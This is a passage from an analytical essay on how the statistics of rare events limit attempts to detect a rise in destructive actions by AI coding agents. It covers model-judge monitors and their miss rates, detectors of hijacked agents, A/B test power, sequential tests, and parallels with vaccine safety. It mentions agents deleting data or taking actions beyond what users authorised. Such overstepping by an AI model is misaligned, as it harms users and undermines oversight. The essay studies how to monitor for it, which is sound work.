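Reviewing the flags doesn't recover destructive actions that the labeller never flagged. If it finds a share s of them, n sessions are worth only sn sessions to the rule of three, and a record with no events bounds the rate at

3/(sn)

With three million sessions and a sensitivity of 80%, the bound is 1.25 per million instead of one. With a sensitivity of 20%, it is five per million. The bound is therefore only as accurate as the company's estimate of the sensitivity, s. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model judge had a sensitivity of about 20% on fault patterns in agents that handle transactions for real customers. It argues that one cannot infer anything about the true rate from a judge's report of almost no faults without independent human data.

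The miss rate is hard to measure when real cases are rare. Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%, so the upper bound on the event rate after three million sessions with no detected events could be from 1.1 to 1.4 per million. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, and a model may miss actions that nobody noticed more often.

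Instead of relying on flags, the company could have people examine a random sample of sessions. If they examine 1% of ten million sessions, the test has only 100,000 observations. Finding no destructive actions in them leaves an upper bound on the rate of 30 per million. To detect a rise from one to two per million, reviewers would have to examine 23.5 million sessions per arm, so at 1% sampling the company would have to run 2.35 billion sessions per arm.

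Facebook ran into this limit at much higher rates. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company sends a small sample of posts to human labellers. When only one post in 10,000 to 100,000 breaks the rules, the sample contains no violations on many days, so the paper suggests reporting an upper bound on the rate.

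A sample can concentrate on sessions that look risky, as long as the analysis weights each one to correct for its higher chance of selection. At Pinterest, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. If destructive actions occur in one session per million, an elevenfold increase would still yield only about one in 100,000 reviewed sessions. Concentrating the sample further can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the most aggressive setting made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate setting did, because a few sampled items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

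Random samples are also a poor way to find out what the labeller misses. If reviewers examine 100,000 unflagged sessions and find no destructive actions, the labeller could still be missing up to 30 per million sessions, thirty times the assumed baseline. Measuring sensitivity therefore requires sessions with known faults, which in practice have to be planted.

### How accurate model judges are

Several studies from 2026 insert faults into records of agents' work and test whether a language model finds them. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk where a script handles every request correctly, then introduced one error at a time, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility. Each faulty run therefore had a matching correct run, and every label was exact.

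A mid-sized model that checked each step flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. The same model flagged 33% of the correct runs when it saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and a smaller model that checked each step flagged every correct run. With zero flags in 100 correct runs, the 95% interval for the false-flag rate still extends to 3.6%, or 36,000 per million correct runs.

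Mohammadi's pairs also show why sensitivity alone can mislead. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that read only the reply could not detect them. The judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct versions paired with them just as often. Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference between the two flag rates, which corresponds to s − f, the factor that shrinks a recorded rise. For these faults the difference is zero, so this judge would not reveal an increase in them however many sessions the test included.

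The information available to a judge also matters in medicine. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted 416 errors in the work of agents that handle patient records. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. Model judges combined with a rule-based checker with access to the full patient record detected 97% of the errors. For the coding agent, this suggests comparing files and databases before and after a session instead of relying on the agent's account of its work.

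Rules are not automatically safer than models. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of 847 patterns on records of coding agents. The set detected 86% of harmful runs, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. A false-positive rate measured on tidy test cases also may not hold in ordinary use. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule about the order of steps that raised no false alarms on his 100 correct runs, but when a real agent did the same job, the rule flagged 27 of 47 runs that his main checker had passed.

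A detector can also score well on a standard measure and still be useless for rare events. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one that ranked a hijacked run above a normal one 88% of the time. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with one run in 1,000 hijacked, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real. These figures imply it flags about 20% of normal runs. If one run in a million were hijacked, about one alert in 250,000 would be real.

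All of these labellers have false-positive rates far above one per million. The lowest rate measured on a large sample of real agent activity is Anthropic's 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls, or 4,000 per million calls. If errors are independent and a session has 61 calls, the average in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, this check would wrongly flag about 22% of harmless sessions.

Tests of this size also could not show that a labeller wrongly flags no more than one harmless session per million. By the rule of three, that would take about three million harmless sessions with no false flags. Someone would first have to confirm that all three million were harmless, which requires a labeller more accurate than the one being tested. A simulator such as Mohammadi's can produce any number of runs with known labels, but they would not be real sessions.

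Model labels do work in A/B tests of more common outcomes. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe a system at Pinterest that estimates how often users see certain kinds of content in about 100 experiments a day. In one experiment, a filter cut the share of views going to one category from 3.6% to 2.9%, and the change was easy to detect using model labels. That category was about 36,000 times as common as a destructive action that occurs at a rate of one per million.

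### Correcting for known error rates

If the company knows s and f, it can solve the formula for the recorded rate to recover the true one:

true rate = (recorded rate − f)/(s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and recent work applies it to model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates s and f from human-labelled cases and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both. The correction divides by s − f, so it becomes unstable when that difference is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

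The correction removes bias but doesn't recover the precision lost to false positives. If f is the same in both arms of an A/B test, it cancels out of the difference between them. Dividing the recorded rise by s − f then enlarges the estimate and its error by the same factor, so the company would still need 15.7 billion sessions per arm at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

For a single version, the correction depends on knowing f extremely well. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test converts the limit into the rate the judge would record, then makes that threshold stricter to allow for uncertainty in s and f. The paper's example uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

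The same method does not work for a limit of one per million. Suppose f is 0.1% and the company estimates it from 10,000 harmless sessions that people have checked. The estimate has a standard error of 316 per million, over 300 times the limit. Even an agent that never destroyed anything would almost always fail the test. People would have to check about six billion harmless sessions to give such an agent an 80% chance of passing.

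An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge's labels on a much larger set to make that estimate more precise. This avoids estimating s and f, but a human-labelled set of ordinary size would contain no destructive actions. For events this rare, human time is better spent checking each flag than estimating the judge's error rates, because checking removes the false positives.

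Clustering and labelling errors occur together, and the analysis has to allow for both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of reviews of scientific papers, where a model judged whether pairs of comments made the same point. The study resamples whole papers at random 10,000 times, each time drawing new values of s and f from the range consistent with the human labels and applying Rogan and Gladen's correction. The coding-agent company could do the same with users in place of papers, if it had enough affected users for the resamples to vary realistically.

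That method assumes that s and f are constant across cases, which is doubtful when the two versions leave different evidence of consent. The company can check part of this by inserting the same destructive actions into session records from both versions and comparing how often the labeller finds them. Having people review the flags without knowing which version each came from would show whether the false-positive rates differ.

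## How many sessions an experiment collects before it must end

Even with independent sessions and perfect labels, the coding-agent company needs about 47 million sessions, split evenly between the arms, to detect a rise from one to two destructive actions per million. The argument that ordinary experiments are too short to collect them has four steps:

1. Most A/B tests end within about two weeks.
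2. For part of that time, only a small share of users gets the new version.
3. An agent with a million sessions a day and a baseline of one per million will cause only about 14 destructive actions in two weeks.
4. The power of a test depends on the number of events, so a test with so few will probably miss a rise of one per million.

The argument is sound for an agent of that size. An experiment on an agent with 25 million sessions a day could finish in two days at the same baseline, but not at a much higher baseline.

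### How long experiments run

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities put the usual length of an experiment at between three days and three months. *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019), which drew on 13 organisations, including Google, Amazon and Netflix, found that most experiments ran for two weeks or less.

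At least seven platforms have run tests of a single feature for three months or more, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Airbnb's pricing tests typically last four months, and Facebook ran a notifications test for over a year. Kohavi and colleagues planned six weeks for their test of rounded buttons on a theme park's website and 16 weeks for the same kind of test on two Norwegian shopping sites. The Norwegian tests collected about two million users each. All of these button tests measured clicks, which are far more common than destructive actions.

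Companies also usually give the new version to a small group first, rather than to half their users, and enlarge the group in stages if nothing goes wrong. *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, from Microsoft, describes a rollout that goes from 1% of traffic to 5% and then 10%. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) found in *SQR* that the average experiment at LinkedIn went through four stages of about six days each. Teams there spent almost as long at 5% of traffic as at 50%, although a small group gives a much less precise result.

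The early stages protect users from serious faults. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) tested a system that checks the results every hour and raises the new version's share of traffic daily, such as from 1% to 5%, 20% and 50%. With a million sessions a day, the first day would expose 10,000 sessions, enough to reveal a fault that affects one session in 1,000. The four days would expose 760,000 sessions in total. If the new version causes two destructive actions per million sessions, there is a 22% chance that none would occur in that time.

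### How much traffic AI agents have

The published figures for AI agents are mostly counts of users. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that its coding agent, Codex, had more than five million weekly users (*Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026). By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for office work, had over 35 million weekly users combined, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Part of the increase comes from counting a second product.

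Converting users into sessions requires guessing how many sessions each user has. If each of the 35 million users had one session a week, the two products would handle five million sessions a day, and at five sessions a week they would handle 25 million. Heavy users could raise the total further. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

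Research samples are much smaller than the traffic they come from. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person in seven months, although Anthropic says that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. The study also excluded non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity, so its sample can't be used to estimate total traffic. If the rate of a harmful event rose from one to two per million sessions, an A/B test that split 400,000 sessions evenly would have an expected count of 0.2 events in one arm and 0.4 in the other.

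### What two weeks can detect

Suppose the company's agent handles a million sessions a day, and half of them go to each version from the first day. After two weeks, each arm has seven million sessions. If the rate rises from one to two per million, the expected counts are 7 and 14, a gap of seven events. The gap has a standard deviation of 4.6 and must reach nine before the test raises an alarm, so the power is 33%. An exact calculation gives about the same power for the E-test and 26% for the conditional test, so the company would miss the doubling at least two times in three.

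The smallest rise this test would detect with 80% power is about 2.2 per million, which would more than triple the baseline. At a baseline of ten per million, the smallest detectable rise is 5.3 per million, and the power to detect a rise of one per million is only 8%. At a baseline of zero, two weeks is almost long enough, since the conditional test would detect a rise of one per million 70% of the time and the E-test 92%.

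The next table gives the time needed for 80% power to detect a rise of one per million, with an even split throughout.

| Sessions a day | Baseline of 1 per million | Baseline of 10 per million | Baseline of 100 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 471 days | 9 years | 86 years |
| 1 million | 47 days | 330 days | 8.6 years |
| 10 million | 5 days | 33 days | 316 days |
| 100 million | 12 hours | 3 days | 32 days |

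The shortest times come from arithmetic alone and don't account for how behavior varies over time. A 12-hour test would miss whatever people do at other times of day or at weekends. Xu and colleagues advise running the main stage for at least a week, partly because a one-day test gives too much weight to heavy users.

### Small rollouts

Testing the new version on a small share of sessions limits the harm it can do each day, but the test takes much longer. If q is the share of sessions in the treatment arm, the total number of sessions needed in both arms is

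N = (z_alpha + z_beta)² × [(p0 + d)/q + p0/(1 − q)]/d²

The fraction with q in the denominator is the treatment arm's contribution to the variance, and it grows quickly as q shrinks. For a rise from one to two per million, the formula gives these totals:

| Share in treatment | Total sessions | Sessions in treatment | Time at one million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 million | 23.5 million | 47 days |
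| 10% | 166 million | 16.6 million | 166 days |
| 5% | 322 million | 16.1 million | 322 days |
| 1% | 1.58 billion | 15.8 million | 4.3 years |

A 1% rollout measures the old version's rate very precisely, but the new version's count still varies by chance. The company has to wait for enough treated sessions to reduce that variation. After two weeks it would have 140,000. Even if the new version had doubled the rate, there would be a 76% chance of no destructive actions in those sessions.

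The formula overstates the number of sessions needed when the arms are very unequal in size. It sets the alarm threshold using the treatment arm's variance under a doubled rate, which is larger than its variance when the versions are equally safe. An exact calculation for the 1% rollout gives about 1.2 billion sessions, 12 million of them treated, which would still take more than three years to collect.

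Experiment teams also have reasons besides safety to keep rollouts small. Twitter's *Bucket size estimation for A/B experiments* explains that if every test used half the users, people could end up in several tests at once, and it would be hard to work out what each person should see. It recommends using 1% of traffic when that is enough to measure the effect, but 1% is almost never enough for an outcome as rare as destructive actions.

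### Whether the largest products have enough traffic

An agent with 25 million sessions a day collects 175 million sessions per arm in two weeks if all of them go into one evenly split test. That is slightly more than the 165 million needed at a baseline of ten events per million sessions. An ordinary experiment would therefore be long enough for a company of OpenAI's size if it has that baseline and can put that much traffic into one test.

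OpenAI's other products would not help much. ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Business Standard, but an ordinary conversation gives the chatbot no opportunity to delete the user's files. Including these conversations would add no deletions to either arm, so it would not increase the experiment's power. According to Microsoft, the minimum sample size from a power calculation applies to the users whom the change directly affects.

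The experiment may not get all of the agent's sessions either, because other teams will want to test new models, tools and prices on the same users. Xu and colleagues note that most experiments at LinkedIn run independently, with each user in many of them, so a test can usually have all the traffic. Sharing users works less well when two experiments change the same behaviour. For example, a new model and fewer confirmations could both affect how often the agent deletes something, and the combination might be worse than either change alone. If a company kept ten such experiments separate, each would get 2.5 million of the 25 million daily sessions. Detecting a rise of one per million would then take 19 days at a baseline of one per million and 132 days at ten per million.

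Business customers reduce the usable traffic further. Microsoft says administrators may insist that everyone in their organisation gets the same version. The company then has to assign whole organisations to an arm. Sessions in the same organisation share systems and permissions, which increases the clustering.

The low baseline is the most doubtful assumption. OpenAI says Dots, the agent it launched in September 2026, needs explicit consent before permanently deleting data, which should keep such deletions rare, but the actual rate is still unknown. At 100 per million, the test with 25 million sessions a day would take 126 days. At the 535 per million implied by Tang and colleagues' unreliable count, it would take almost two years.

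### Whether the company can run the test for longer

A company with a million sessions a day and a baseline of one per million could run the test for 47 days, and other companies have run longer tests. At a baseline of ten per million, the test would take 330 days, which is longer than almost any product experiment, and a test that long has problems besides the wait.

As the design effect implies, extra days add less information than extra users. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, examined 500 experiments at YouTube. For the number of sessions with a crash, 14 days of data made the confidence interval 58% narrower than one day did. If each day had brought entirely new users, the interval would have been 73% narrower after 14 days, and about six days would have been enough to make it 58% narrower. Their formula is equivalent to the design effect with days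 in place of sessions, and the 14-day result implies a correlation of about 0.11 between a user's crashes on different days. At that correlation, a 47-day test would provide only as much information as seven to eight days of new users, compared with about six for a 14-day test. The correlation may well be much lower for destructive actions, because chance accounts for more of the variation when events are so rare. If so, extra days would help more.

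The agent will also change. According to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, within days of releasing its GPT-5.6 model in July 2026, OpenAI cut the amount of text that Codex could work with at once from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens (short units of text) and reversed an experimental setting for how intensively the model reasons. OpenAI introduced another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, 82 days after GPT-5.6. If both arms receive each update at the same time, the comparison remains fair, but the result is an average over several models. Removing confirmations might do no harm with one model and a great deal with another.

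How people use agents also changes within months. In the Claude Code sample, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. An agent that works on live systems probably has more opportunities to destroy something important. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. A 330-day test might therefore estimate the average effect over a mix of tasks that is out of date by the time the test ends.

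Users who lose data may also stop using the product. If the new version does more damage, more of its vulnerable users will leave, and the gap in harm rates between the arms will shrink as the test goes on. Assigning users at random at the start does not prevent this.

Finally, the test itself can harm users in the treatment arm. If the new version adds one destructive action per million sessions, the 47-day test will cause about 24 extra incidents, and the 330-day test about 165. Releasing the new version to everyone would cause 365 a year, so even the longer test could prevent more harm than it causes if the company acts on the result. At a baseline of 100 per million, the test would take 8.6 years and cause almost 1,600 extra incidents. It would be hard to justify continuing that test just to reach the planned sample size.

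The 1% rollout needs 12 million treated sessions instead of 23.5 million, which halves the expected number of extra incidents. In the usual case, however, Xu and colleagues warn that a long test on a small share of traffic can do more damage than a short test at 50%. In their example, a change that cuts revenue by 1% loses more money in two weeks at 10% of traffic than in two days at 50%, and the smaller test still fails to detect the loss. The company would face the same problem if it stopped its 1% rollout after a few months.

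### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The company will want to check the counts before the 47 days are up so that it can withdraw a much more harmful version immediately. But an ordinary significance test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if the company analyses the data once, at a time chosen in advance. If the company stops at the first significant result, each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that ten evenly spaced checks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 19% for data that follow a bell curve.

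Repeated testing also inflates the false-alarm rate when counts are small. If the company applies the one-sided conditional test after every destructive action, stopping no later than the 24th, two equally safe versions have an 11% chance of triggering a false alarm, more than twice the intended 5%. This figure is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that would trigger an alarm.

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald devised a test for data that arrive one at a time. It keeps a running likelihood ratio between two hypotheses, which for the coding agent could be that the rate of destructive actions is unchanged and that it has doubled. A destructive action comes from the treatment arm with probability 1/2 if the rate is unchanged and 2/3 if it has doubled. Each event in the treatment arm therefore multiplies the ratio by 4/3, and each event in the control arm multiplies it by 2/3. The company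 stops and reports a rise if the ratio reaches an upper limit, or stops and accepts the new version if it reaches a lower one.

With a 2.5% chance of wrongly reporting a rise and 80% power, the limits are about 32 and 0.2. By Wald's approximations, the test ends after an average of 43 events if the rate has doubled and 25 if it has not. The fixed-length test would collect an average of 71 events if the rate has doubled. At a baseline of one per million, the company would need on average 14 million sessions per arm to detect the doubling, instead of 23.5 million. These are averages, and an individual test could run longer than the fixed-length one.

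### The maximized sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test requires the company to specify the size of the rise. If it tests for a doubling and the new version is ten times as harmful, the ratio grows more slowly than it would if the company had specified a tenfold rise. Kulldorff and colleagues solved this problem with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which they developed for monitoring drug and vaccine safety. At every check, MaxSPRT compares "no rise" with whichever rise fits the data best.

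*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets out the procedure for the general case. With equal arms and x of the k events so far in the treatment arm, the best-fitting share is x/k, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

x ln(2x/k) + (k − x) ln(2(k − x)/k)

The test sets this to zero if the treatment arm has no more than half of the events. The best-fitting rise always fits the data at least as well as any other, so the threshold has to be higher than for an ordinary test. The experimenter calculates it beforehand from the intended false-alarm rate, the number of checks and the maximum amount of data.

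If the company checks the test after every event and ends it after at most 24 events, a threshold of 3.42 keeps the false-alarm rate to 4.6%. This rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that reach the threshold. The table compares the counts needed for an alarm with those needed in a single one-sided test.

| Events in control | Fewest treatment events, one planned check | Fewest treatment events, check after every event |
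|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 |

The higher counts make a modest rise harder to detect. If the rate has doubled, one check after 24 events detects it 42% of the time, while checking after every event detects it 32% of the time. The company has to allow for a longer test to recover the lost power.

In return, the company can detect a much larger rise quickly. If the new version causes ten destructive actions per million sessions and the old one causes one, there is a 62% chance that the first five destructive actions all occur in the treatment arm. If they do, they would raise an alarm after about one day at a million sessions a day.

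*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports a trial of MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million insured people. MaxSPRT detected the known risk for four of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs used as negative controls.

Medical surveillance often compares new cases with a historical rate, which can mislead. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how a US monitoring programme tried sequential tests on two types of whooping-cough vaccine. The older type appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, contrary to earlier studies. The recorded rate of seizures had been rising, most likely because the programme had improved its data collection. The coding-agent company avoids this problem by running both arms at the same time.

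Late corrections also cause difficulty because sequential tests generally assume that data from earlier checks do not change, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. A user might not notice a missing folder for two weeks, and human reviewers might reject a flag that the company has already counted. The company could wait until each day's labels are final before including that day in the test, but this delays every alarm.

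### Anytime-valid tests

MaxSPRT's false-alarm rate holds only up to a maximum number of events set in advance. If the test reaches its maximum of 24 events with a suspicious but inconclusive result, the company cannot extend it without risking more false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) describes a test with no such maximum, whose false-alarm rate holds however often the company checks the results and whenever it decides to stop.

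Their method also uses a likelihood ratio, but it averages over all possible rises and falls instead of choosing the best-fitting one. With equal arms, and with every possible share of events in the treatment arm equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of a difference after k events, x of them in the treatment arm, are

2ᵏ × x! × (k − x)!/(k + 1)!

The odds start at 1 and are still 1 after the first event. The second event raises them to 4/3 if it falls in the same arm as the first, and lowers them to 2/3 if it falls in the other arm. When the versions are equally safe, both outcomes are equally likely, so the average remains 1. Later events don't change this average either.

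The odds therefore behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar, can't go into debt and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, the gambler would end up with more than one dollar on average, and the bets wouldn't be fair. So if the company raises an alarm when the odds reach 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the test runs forever.

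This freedom raises the thresholds further. The company needs eight events against none, 11 against one, or 29 against ten, compared with six, eight and 23 for the ordinary two-sided conditional test. If the rate has doubled from one to two per million and the counts stay in that proportion, the odds reach 20 at 60 events against 30. At a million sessions a day, that takes 60 days, compared with 47 for the fixed test. Lindon and Malek suggest giving more weight to small differences when experimenters expect them, which would lower the number of events needed to detect a doubling but raise it for a very harmful version.

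The test can save a lot of time when events are frequent. In one example from a streaming company, it identified the better of two sign-up pages in about one week instead of nine. In another, it detected a fault in new software in less than a second. The company counts an event every time a video starts, and the fault prevented some videos from starting on about 60% of devices. The coding-agent experiment would record an average of only 1.5 destructive actions a day even if the rate doubled, so no method of analysis could produce an answer nearly as fast.

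The test uses only which arm each successive event falls in, so the underlying rate can change from hour to hour as long as the ratio between the versions' rates stays the same. This is especially useful for a fast-growing product, because the company does not have to predict its traffic or know its baseline rate. If removing confirmations becomes more dangerous as people give the agent harder work, the ratio changes, and the estimate becomes an average over the period.

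With either sequential test, the company should count affected users instead of sessions, since five affected sessions from a single user would trigger MaxSPRT.

### Halting at the first destructive action

A company might want a simpler and apparently safer rule, which is to halt the test as soon as the new version causes one destructive action. Its value depends almost entirely on the baseline. Over two weeks, the new version would have seven million sessions. If it is exactly as safe as the old one, the chance of at least one event, and so of a false halt, is 1 − e^(−np0):

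| Baseline | Chance of a false halt |
|---|---|
| 1 per million | 99.9% |
| 1 per 10 million | 50% |
| 1 per 100 million | 6.8% |

At a rate of one destructive action per million sessions, the rule would halt almost every test, including tests of safer versions. A new version that halved the rate would still cause at least one destructive action in 97% of tests. The company would then keep the more harmful existing version because it had never applied the rule to that version.

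If the current version causes one event per hundred million sessions, the rule halts only 7% of tests of an equally safe version and 99.9% of tests of a version that adds one event per million. With half a million treated sessions a day, the rule would catch the more harmful version in about two days on average, after a single destructive action in the treatment arm.

To justify the rule, though, the company has to show that its baseline is that low. By the rule of three, this takes about 300 million sessions of the old version with no destructive actions, or 300 days of traffic at a million sessions a day. A company that has kept and labelled all its past sessions might have such a record. It would also need a labeller that almost never makes a mistake, because a false-positive rate of one per million would halt nearly every test even if the agent never destroyed anything.

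Allowing a few events before halting makes the rule usable at somewhat higher baselines. At a baseline of one event per ten million sessions, halting at the third event instead of the first lowers the chance of a false halt from 50% to 3.4%, and the rule still has a 98% chance of stopping a version that adds one event per million sessions. The company could also pause the rollout at the first event while engineers check whether a missing confirmation contributed. If the old version would have done the same damage, the company can resume the test and keep the event in the count.

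## Rare harms in vaccine trials, road tests and critical software

A vaccine maker faces much the same problem as the coding-agent company. It tests a vaccine on thousands of healthy people and then sells it to millions, so a harm too rare to show up in the trial can still affect many of them.

### Intussusception after the first rotavirus vaccine

In August 1998, US regulators approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. A few vaccinated infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, but the excess was not statistically significant. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the trials were not designed to measure this risk. Officials listed the risk on the package insert and watched for cases in the national database of adverse-event reports. Within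 a year the database held 15 reports of intussusception, and the US suspended vaccination. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* reports 101 confirmed cases by the time the maker withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

The 15 reports could not give a rate, because doctors report only some cases and infants also get intussusception without the vaccine. A national case-control study, which compared the vaccination histories of infants with and without the condition, then found a higher risk from the third day after vaccination. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* gives the estimate as one extra case per 10,000 recipients, with a range of one in 5,000 to one in 12,000. Three to seven days after the first dose, the risk was more than 30 times normal.

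The makers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each enrolled over 60,000 infants to exclude a similar risk. If half of 60,000 infants get the vaccine and none of them develops intussusception, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one case per 10,000. But some infants would have developed it anyway, and a risk like RotaShield's would have added only three cases among 30,000 vaccinated infants.

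*Childhood Intussusception* reports that the trials excluded a risk similar to RotaShield's. The strength of that evidence depends on when the cases occurred. Suppose that one infant in 2,000 develops intussusception within a year. An arm of 30,000 would then have about 15 background cases, and three more would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. But only 0.2 background cases would be expected between the third and seventh days after the first dose. Three cases in those five days would be strong evidence of harm, because chance alone would produce that many in about one trial in 800.

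Year-long results are much less informative. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* pooled the trials that followed infants for a year and found 37 cases in the vaccine groups and 37 in the control groups. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 fewer cases per 10,000 infants to 1.4 more, so even the combined trials could not rule out one extra case per 10,000.

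After licensing, studies in some countries did find a smaller risk. *Childhood Intussusception* gives one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants, and *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* gives a range of about one to six per 100,000 across five countries. In an arm of 30,000 infants, that range amounts to between 0.3 and 1.8 extra cases. To detect one extra case per 100,000, a trial would need about 790,000 infants in each arm, even if intussusception never occurred without the vaccine.

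Health authorities kept using the new vaccines because rotavirus was far more dangerous. Before vaccination, it killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, and RotaShield's withdrawal had delayed efforts to prevent those deaths. The coding-agent company has a weaker case for accepting a small increase in harm, because it offers only a few seconds saved per session in return.

### Guillain-Barré syndrome after RSV vaccination

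In 2025 the US drug regulator, the FDA, required a warning about Guillain-Barré syndrome on two vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). In this rare disorder, the immune system damages nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. Among people aged 65 and over, the FDA estimated nine extra cases per million doses of Pfizer's Abrysvo and seven per million doses of GSK's Arexvy.

The trials were far too small to measure risks of this size. About 22,000 people received Abrysvo, and two of them developed the syndrome or a variant of it within eight days. About 16,000 received Arexvy, and one developed the syndrome after nine days. At the rates the FDA later estimated, the vaccines would have caused an average of 0.2 cases among the Abrysvo recipients and 0.1 among the Arexvy recipients. Two cases against none in equal arms gives a two-sided p-value of 50% in the conditional test, so a comparison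 with the placebo group could not have established whether the vaccine raised the risk.

Medical records provide a baseline for judging those two cases. *Assessing the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome in older adults* puts the annual incidence in the UK at about 1.5 per 100,000 people. At that rate, 22,000 people would have an average of 0.04 cases in 42 days, and the chance of two or more would be 0.07%. Older men get the syndrome more often, but even a background rate three times as high would raise that chance only to 0.6%. Because this calculation covers one illness chosen after the cases appeared, it is a reason to investigate, not proof of harm. The FDA required the manufacturers to study the risk in about 1.5 million people vaccinated with Abrysvo and 1.9 million with Arexvy.

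The FDA's own study used claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. It compared the number of people who developed the syndrome in days 1 to 42 after vaccination with the number who developed it in days 43 to 90. If the vaccine has no effect, each of these cases has a 42-in-90 chance, or 47%, of falling in the first period. The calculation resembles the conditional test, with time periods in place of arms.

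In an invented example, two million doses are followed by 30 cases in the first period and 14 in the second. Based on the second period, about 12 background cases would be expected in the first, which leaves 18 extra cases, or nine per million doses. Chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. Because each patient is compared with themselves at another time, lasting differences between people, such as age or chronic illness, cannot explain the gap.

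The study detected an increase that the trials could not, mainly because the insurance records covered far more people. To detect nine extra cases per million, a randomised trial would need between 1.2 and 2 million people in each arm, assuming a background rate of two to six cases per million in 42 days. Because the study used a self-controlled design, it did not need a comparable group of unvaccinated people.

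The second period is a poor baseline if the vaccine's effect lasts beyond day 42, and a wave of infections during either period can distort the comparison. The FDA concluded that the evidence suggested a higher risk but was not enough to show that the vaccines caused it. A review of RSV vaccine studies, *Respiratory syncytial virus vaccination in systemic autoimmune rheumatic diseases*, gives a range of about 5 to 23 extra cases per million doses. It also cites estimates that vaccination prevents about 50 RSV hospital admissions for each extra case of the syndrome.

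Voluntary reports had suggested much lower figures. An *Erratum* (2024) to an early US safety report lists 28 reports of the syndrome in the national database, with rates of 4.4 per million doses of Abrysvo and 1.8 per million doses of Arexvy. The FDA's estimates of the extra cases alone are about twice as high for Abrysvo and four times as high for Arexvy. The age groups differ slightly, but if the FDA's estimates are right, many cases went unreported.

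The coding-agent company could not copy the FDA's design directly. A vaccine's effect on the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome fades within weeks, whereas a user who moves to the new agent stays exposed to it. Comparing the same user before and after the switch would mix the effect of the new version with changes in the user's work and in the underlying model. Randomly assigning users avoids this problem and makes the company's design better than the FDA's. But the company has no equivalent of medical records. Hospitals diagnose Guillain-Barré syndrome and bill for it even when nobody suspects a vaccine, while deleted folders go unrecorded unless the company looks for them.

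### The mileage needed to test driverless cars

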